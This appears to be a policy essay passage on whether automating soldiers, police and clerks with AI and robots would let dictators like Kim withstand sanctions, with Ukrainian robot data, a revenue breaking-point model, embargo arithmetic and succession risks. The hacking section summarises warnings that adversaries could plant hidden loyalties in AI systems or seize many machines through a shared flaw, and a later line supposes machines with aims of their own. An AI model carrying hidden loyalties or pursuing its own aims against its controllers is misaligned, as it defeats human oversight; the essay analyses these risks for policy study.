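The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence on whether a ruler could need fewer soldiers. Ukrainian ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Defence Ministry figures in Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). *Україна щодня застосовує понад 1000 роботів* (Ганжа, 2026) gives 31,398 for October and reports that some robots can already do part of their work on their own. A battalion commander said robots handled about 80 percent of one army corps's frontline logistics, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*.

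Few of these robots fight. In one brigade described in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026), about 95 percent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2 percent are combat. But some attacks do take place without soldiers. In July an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun on a Russian-held spit of land, where it engaged targets. In the autumn Ukraine sent 28 armed robots, unaccompanied by soldiers, to attack Russian lines, but Russian drones stopped them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

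Armies also lose robots quickly. Bidochko tells of a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The enemy destroyed six robots on their way to him before a seventh brought him back. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that this forced Russia to put troops and armoured vehicles back on supply runs (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The number is doubtful, since the Ukrainian General Staff's count since 2022 is only 3,213. But the claimed effect is plausible, and it means a ruler who loses his machines may need people again.

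Software can already search camera footage for a face or search millions of messages, which would reduce the need for informants. Arresting people, searching houses and guarding prisons still take officers. Clerical work is easier to automate, though a government that keeps its records on paper would first have to digitise them. A ruler could therefore replace many of his informants and clerks today, but not most of his soldiers, police or prison guards.

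A ruler might not have to replace all his soldiers. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter could succeed with a tenth of the armed forces if the other nine tenths did nothing. The same logic could protect a ruler, because if his officers believed that an automated guard would defeat any coup, most of them would probably stay in their barracks. Kim now uses a Guard Command of about 50,000 men to protect himself from coups.

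Cost is a bigger obstacle in poor countries. The Forethought paper cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to own and run, which mass production could reduce to less than $1. At $1 an hour, a robot working day and night would cost $8,760 a year, about seven times North Korea's income per head. Even if it did the work of three people, it would cost more than twice their combined pay at that average income. But cameras and small drones are cheaper, and rulers like Kim and Isaias would automate more for loyalty than to save money.

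### Which kinds of pressure would still work

If a ruler automated most of his forces and administration, fewer people could turn against him. This would weaken indirect foreign pressure, but not necessarily direct pressure. The table shows how each main kind of pressure would be affected.

| Pressure | How it works | Likely effect on an automated regime |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting income so that insiders defect | Indirect | Weaker, unless machines cost more than the people they replaced |
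| Travel bans and asset freezes on insiders | Indirect | Fewer people to target, though each might matter more |
| Foreign broadcasts and films | Indirect | Much weaker, because the audience could no longer strike or mutiny to much effect |
| Taking in people who flee | Indirect | Much weaker, because the ruler would hardly miss them |
| Boycotts over forced labour | Direct on income | They still cost money, but machines might end the practice anyway |
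| Prosecuting the ruler | Direct | Still possible if he travels or loses power, but with fewer inside witnesses |
| Withholding fuel, chips and spare parts | Direct | As strong as before or stronger, if the sellers cooperate |
| Invasion, bombing or capture | Direct | Still possible, but dependent on how well the machines fight |
| Hacking or switching off the machines | Direct | Largely new |

Automation might remove some of the abuses that foreigners now campaign against. Turkmenistan would not need to send teachers into the cotton fields if harvesters picked the whole crop, and Isaias would have less use for conscripts to build roads. But a ruler who no longer needs people's work has less reason to keep them healthy or educated. He might let unhappy citizens leave, which would be better for them than today's sealed borders, or he might neglect them.

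Direct pressure might lose some of its strength. Coup-proofing tends to weaken an army, but a ruler with obedient machines could let his units coordinate freely. He might then be both safe from coups and harder to invade. In Libya, NATO relied on rebels to take the towns while it attacked from the air. If automated police had prevented the uprising, foreign governments would have had to send their own troops or leave Gaddafi in power.

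Outsiders would also know less about such a regime, since much of what they know now comes from defectors and escapees. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong makes a similar point about AI companies, that one run entirely by AI would have no human employees to spy or leak.

Hacking could make up for some of these losses. The Forethought paper warns that military AI systems from a single developer might share the same weaknesses, so an attacker could disable or take over many at once, and that a foreign adversary could plant hidden loyalties in AI systems during development. Both warnings concern coups in democracies, but they apply equally to a dictator who buys his systems abroad. A foreign government that could hardly recruit 50,000 guards might need to find only one software flaw to disable or take over the 50,000 machines that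 replaced them.

### The breaking point with fewer supporters

In the earlier illustration, a ruler had a revenue R of 100, 30 essential supporters (N) who each cost 2 (d), and running costs F of 20. The share of revenue he could lose was

s* = 1 − (Nd + F)/R = 1 − (60 + 20)/100 = 20 percent.

The same formula gives very different results for an automated regime, depending on what the machines cost.

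| Case | Supporters (N) | Running costs (F) | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 30 | 20 | 20% |
| Fewer supporters, same running costs | 5 | 20 | 70% |
| Fewer supporters, expensive machines | 5 | 60 | 30% |
| Expensive machines, same supporters | 30 | 30 | 10% |

With five supporters and unchanged running costs, the ruler can lose 70 percent of his revenue, so hardly any sanctions could bring him down by leaving him short of money. If the machines triple his running costs to 60, he can lose only 30 percent, not much more than he could with 30 supporters. If running costs rose above 70, he would be more exposed than he was with 30 supporters.

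The last row describes an early stage of automation. Ordinary soldiers' pay belongs in F, so replacing conscripts does not reduce N as long as the ruler still depends on their generals. If the machines cost more than the conscripts did, he becomes easier to hurt. A poor dictator might be in this position if he automates his army before he dares to dismiss its commanders.

The effect of sanctions also depends on how much of the ruler's income comes from abroad. If he earns 40 of his 100 abroad, then before automation foreign states have to cut off half of that 40 to reach the breaking point. With five supporters and expensive machines, they have to cut off three quarters. With five supporters and unchanged costs, even a total embargo on his foreign earnings is not enough.

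#### Who sells the parts

The formula includes only money, but a ruler with plenty of money can still run out of parts. If his running costs are mostly for imported chips, motors and batteries, the sellers can stop his machines without persuading anyone to defect, though foreigners have little to withhold if he mostly pays for local wages and home-produced fuel. The closest precedent in the three countries is the UN arms embargo on Eritrea, which helped keep most of the country's military aircraft from being fully operational.

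A partial embargo may achieve nothing, however. For example, a ruler might have 10,000 machines, need 4,000 to keep control, and lose a fifth of his stock to wear each year. With no replacements, he would have about 4,100 after four years and 3,300 after five, which is too few. If he could build or smuggle in 1,000 a year, his stock would never fall below 5,000, because at that level the new machines would replace all those lost. With 500 a year, he would last about seven years. If war raised his losses to half his machines each year and he could not replace them, he would have too few after two years.

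Chips might be the easiest part to withhold. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Davidson, points out that no country can make advanced semiconductors alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. The United States and its allies already restrict exports of AI chips. But recently made foreign components reached North Korean missiles despite UN sanctions. A police state might also need far fewer chips to run AI than a leading company needs to develop it.

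Software is much harder to keep from a ruler. The same essay cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers copied and improved American training techniques. An embargo is therefore more likely to limit how many machines a ruler can keep running than how capable they are.

The sellers must also be willing to withhold the parts. China already avoids using its full leverage over North Korea because it fears a collapse. If the regime depended on Chinese chips and spare parts, China would have even more leverage, and perhaps a way to switch the machines off. But if China used that leverage, Kim's remaining soldiers might be too few to prevent the disorder China fears. Automation could therefore give a patron more leverage and also make it more reluctant to use it.

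### Whether the last few insiders would hold more power

An automated regime would still need some people, at least at first, to maintain the machines, update the software and control access to both. Each of them might be more powerful than a general is today. In the example with five supporters and running costs of 20, the ruler's breaking point would fall back to 20 percent if each supporter demanded 12 instead of 2. If the machines cost 60 to run, it would fall to 20 percent if each demanded only 4.

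How much the people a ruler still needed could get would depend on how easily the ruler could replace them. Five engineers would have little bargaining power if thousands could run the system, but if no one else understood it, they could ask for a great deal or take over. Very small groups have managed coups with ordinary weapons. Hadshar cites 60 soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

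To guard against a coup, a dictator could do what the Forethought paper advises AI companies to do, which is to divide development among separate teams and have several people review all code, so that no insider can secretly change a system. He could also watch five technicians and their families far more closely than he can watch 5,000 officials. Foreign governments would have fewer people to recruit, and those people would be better guarded, but recruiting one of them could be worth more than the defection of dozens of diplomats.

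If AI could maintain and repair itself, the ruler would not even need technicians. With no essential supporters and running costs of 60, the breaking point would be 40 percent. He would have nobody left to bribe or fear, but he would depend completely on the machines doing what he wanted.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that this dependence will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term. AI agents cannot fear punishment or believe in a regime, so "machine loyalty" will be "no loyalty at all" in human terms. Automation would also leave growing numbers of citizens redundant and resentful.

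A dictator doesn't need his guards to love him if they reliably obey, so the objection about loyalty is weaker than it sounds. Many of Kim's officials seem to serve him out of fear rather than conviction. The main danger for him is that the machines might not obey reliably, because of a fault, a hacker or aims of their own. Hadshar accepts that such fears could make people who seek power less willing to rely on AI.

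Citizens the ruler no longer needed might resent him, but North Korea, Turkmenistan and Eritrea suggest that resentment alone rarely threatens a regime if people cannot organise. A ruler who had replaced only half of his security forces would still be in danger, however, because the remaining soldiers and police could sympathise with the people who had lost their jobs.

### Succession in an automated regime

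Hadshar suggests that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values permanently, even after his death. Foreign governments could then no longer hope to outlast him. This would be a smaller loss than it sounds, since North Korea and Turkmenistan have each changed rulers twice without becoming freer.

When the ruler died, someone would still have to take command of the machines, unless his instructions covered everything. If the machines accepted commands only from him and he had named no heir, his relatives and technicians might fight over the passwords. In Turkmenistan, the guard commander who reportedly chose Niyazov's successor soon lost his post. In an automated regime, the person with access to the guard's software might have a similarly brief hold on power. That might be foreign states' best chance in decades to influence the regime, and they could offer recognition, spare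 parts or safe exile.

A ruler could avoid the struggle by registering an heir in advance. But an heir who can already command the machines may not wait for the ruler to die, and Macías's fall in Equatorial Guinea showed the danger of arming a relative. If the heir gains access only when the ruler dies, the heir has a motive to kill him, and someone has to confirm the death. Succession would probably remain a weak point, but it would involve fewer people and give outsiders less time to act.

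### How far the comparison goes

The rulers of these three regimes needed very many people and still survived famine, sanctions, mutiny and defeat in war. Foreign pressure seldom turned insiders against them, even though so many people were in a position to turn. It would probably do even less against a ruler who needed only a handful.

But the survival of these three regimes does not show that outsiders would be helpless against an automated dictatorship either. North Korea has strong deterrents and two patrons, Ethiopia has so far chosen not to overthrow Isaias, and nobody has tried hard to bring down Turkmenistan's government. An automated regime without deterrents or patrons like North Korea's might fall as quickly as Saddam Hussein's did in 2003.

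Poverty also limits the harm all three countries can do abroad, and foreign armies help contain North Korea and Eritrea. A similarly poor and contained regime with automated police would be terrible for its own people, but its neighbours could probably live with it, as these three countries' neighbours do now.

An AI-run state might not be poor, because if machines did most of the work, a ruler could earn large sums without many workers. The ruler would then have even less reason to care whether citizens prospered. The Forethought paper compares this to the resource curse, the tendency of governments that live on oil or minerals to become less accountable.

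*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post, argues that the cost of modern weapons used to favour great powers whose people believed in them, and that cheap smart weapons and robot soldiers may end this advantage. The advantage was never very strong, since North Korea built nuclear weapons with one of the world's poorest economies.

Isolation would make it hard to get rich this way. In the model in Davidson's essay on growth, AI makes an economy's growth rate rise with its size, so that output follows

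Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. An economy three times as large as another would double in a third of the time. Countries that trade freely count as one economy, so an isolated state would fall further and further behind the rest. North Korea's economy is about 0.03 percent of the world's. Even if it had the same AI as everyone else, cutting it off from trade would be a severe punishment under these assumptions.

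**A leading power.** The same model is much less reassuring when applied to a dictatorship in the country that leads in AI. Davidson argues that a country with more than half of world output could cut itself off from everyone else and still outgrow them. The United States' share is now about a quarter, but the Forethought essay suggests that AI could raise it to about 70 percent if the country gained as much as Britain did in the industrial revolution. An embargo on such a state would hurt the countries imposing it at least as badly, whereas those that sanctioned North Korea and Eritrea gave up almost nothing.

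A leading country would still have to stop others from copying its technology, which Davidson thinks would take a large and well-coordinated effort. The essay also sets aside the possibility of an attack by other countries. The LessWrong comment goes further and argues that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a long enough head start, but only if it faced neither of the two main kinds of direct pressure, an attack or a very strict trade embargo.

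Rival states might act before a ruler finished automating, especially if they expected him to become too strong to attack later. But fear of casualties helped stop the United States from bombing North Korea's main nuclear site in 1994, and governments may hesitate even longer over a build-up of machines, which would be slower and less visible.

Threatening a ruler could also make him automate faster. Rulers who fear a foreign attack have reason to spend more on domestic security, and the Forethought paper predicts that military competition will push armies to adopt AI quickly. Ukraine's robot missions, for example, more than tripled in eight months of war. A ruler might keep the machines, which can't run away as conscripts can, after the danger had passed, as Eritrea kept indefinite conscription after the peace of 2018.

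### What would count as evidence

No state has yet automated enough of its security forces to test these predictions. The table lists events that would make each prediction more or less likely.

| Prediction | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on insiders would weaken | A ruler automates his guard, dismisses most of his generals under sanctions and stays in power | Sanctions still lead to coups in heavily automated regimes |
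| Withholding parts would still work | A ruler under embargo grounds his drones and calls up conscripts | He keeps most of his machines running for years with home-made or smuggled parts |
| Force would still work | A foreign army defeats a largely automated one | Automated regimes fight better than the coup-proofed armies they replaced |
| The remaining technicians would be powerful | They win large rewards, or a few of them take over | The ruler replaces them often and without trouble |
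| Succession would remain a weak point | Factions fight over access to the machines when a ruler dies | An heir takes command within hours and removes nobody |
| Nobody could isolate a leading AI power | Countries drop sanctions to keep access to its AI | A large coalition keeps up an embargo despite heavy losses |

Some of this evidence would be easier to get than the rest. Customs records can show a country importing more motors and chips, and satellites can show whether it is still building barracks. Foreigners would probably take longest to learn of a quarrel between a ruler and his few remaining technicians.
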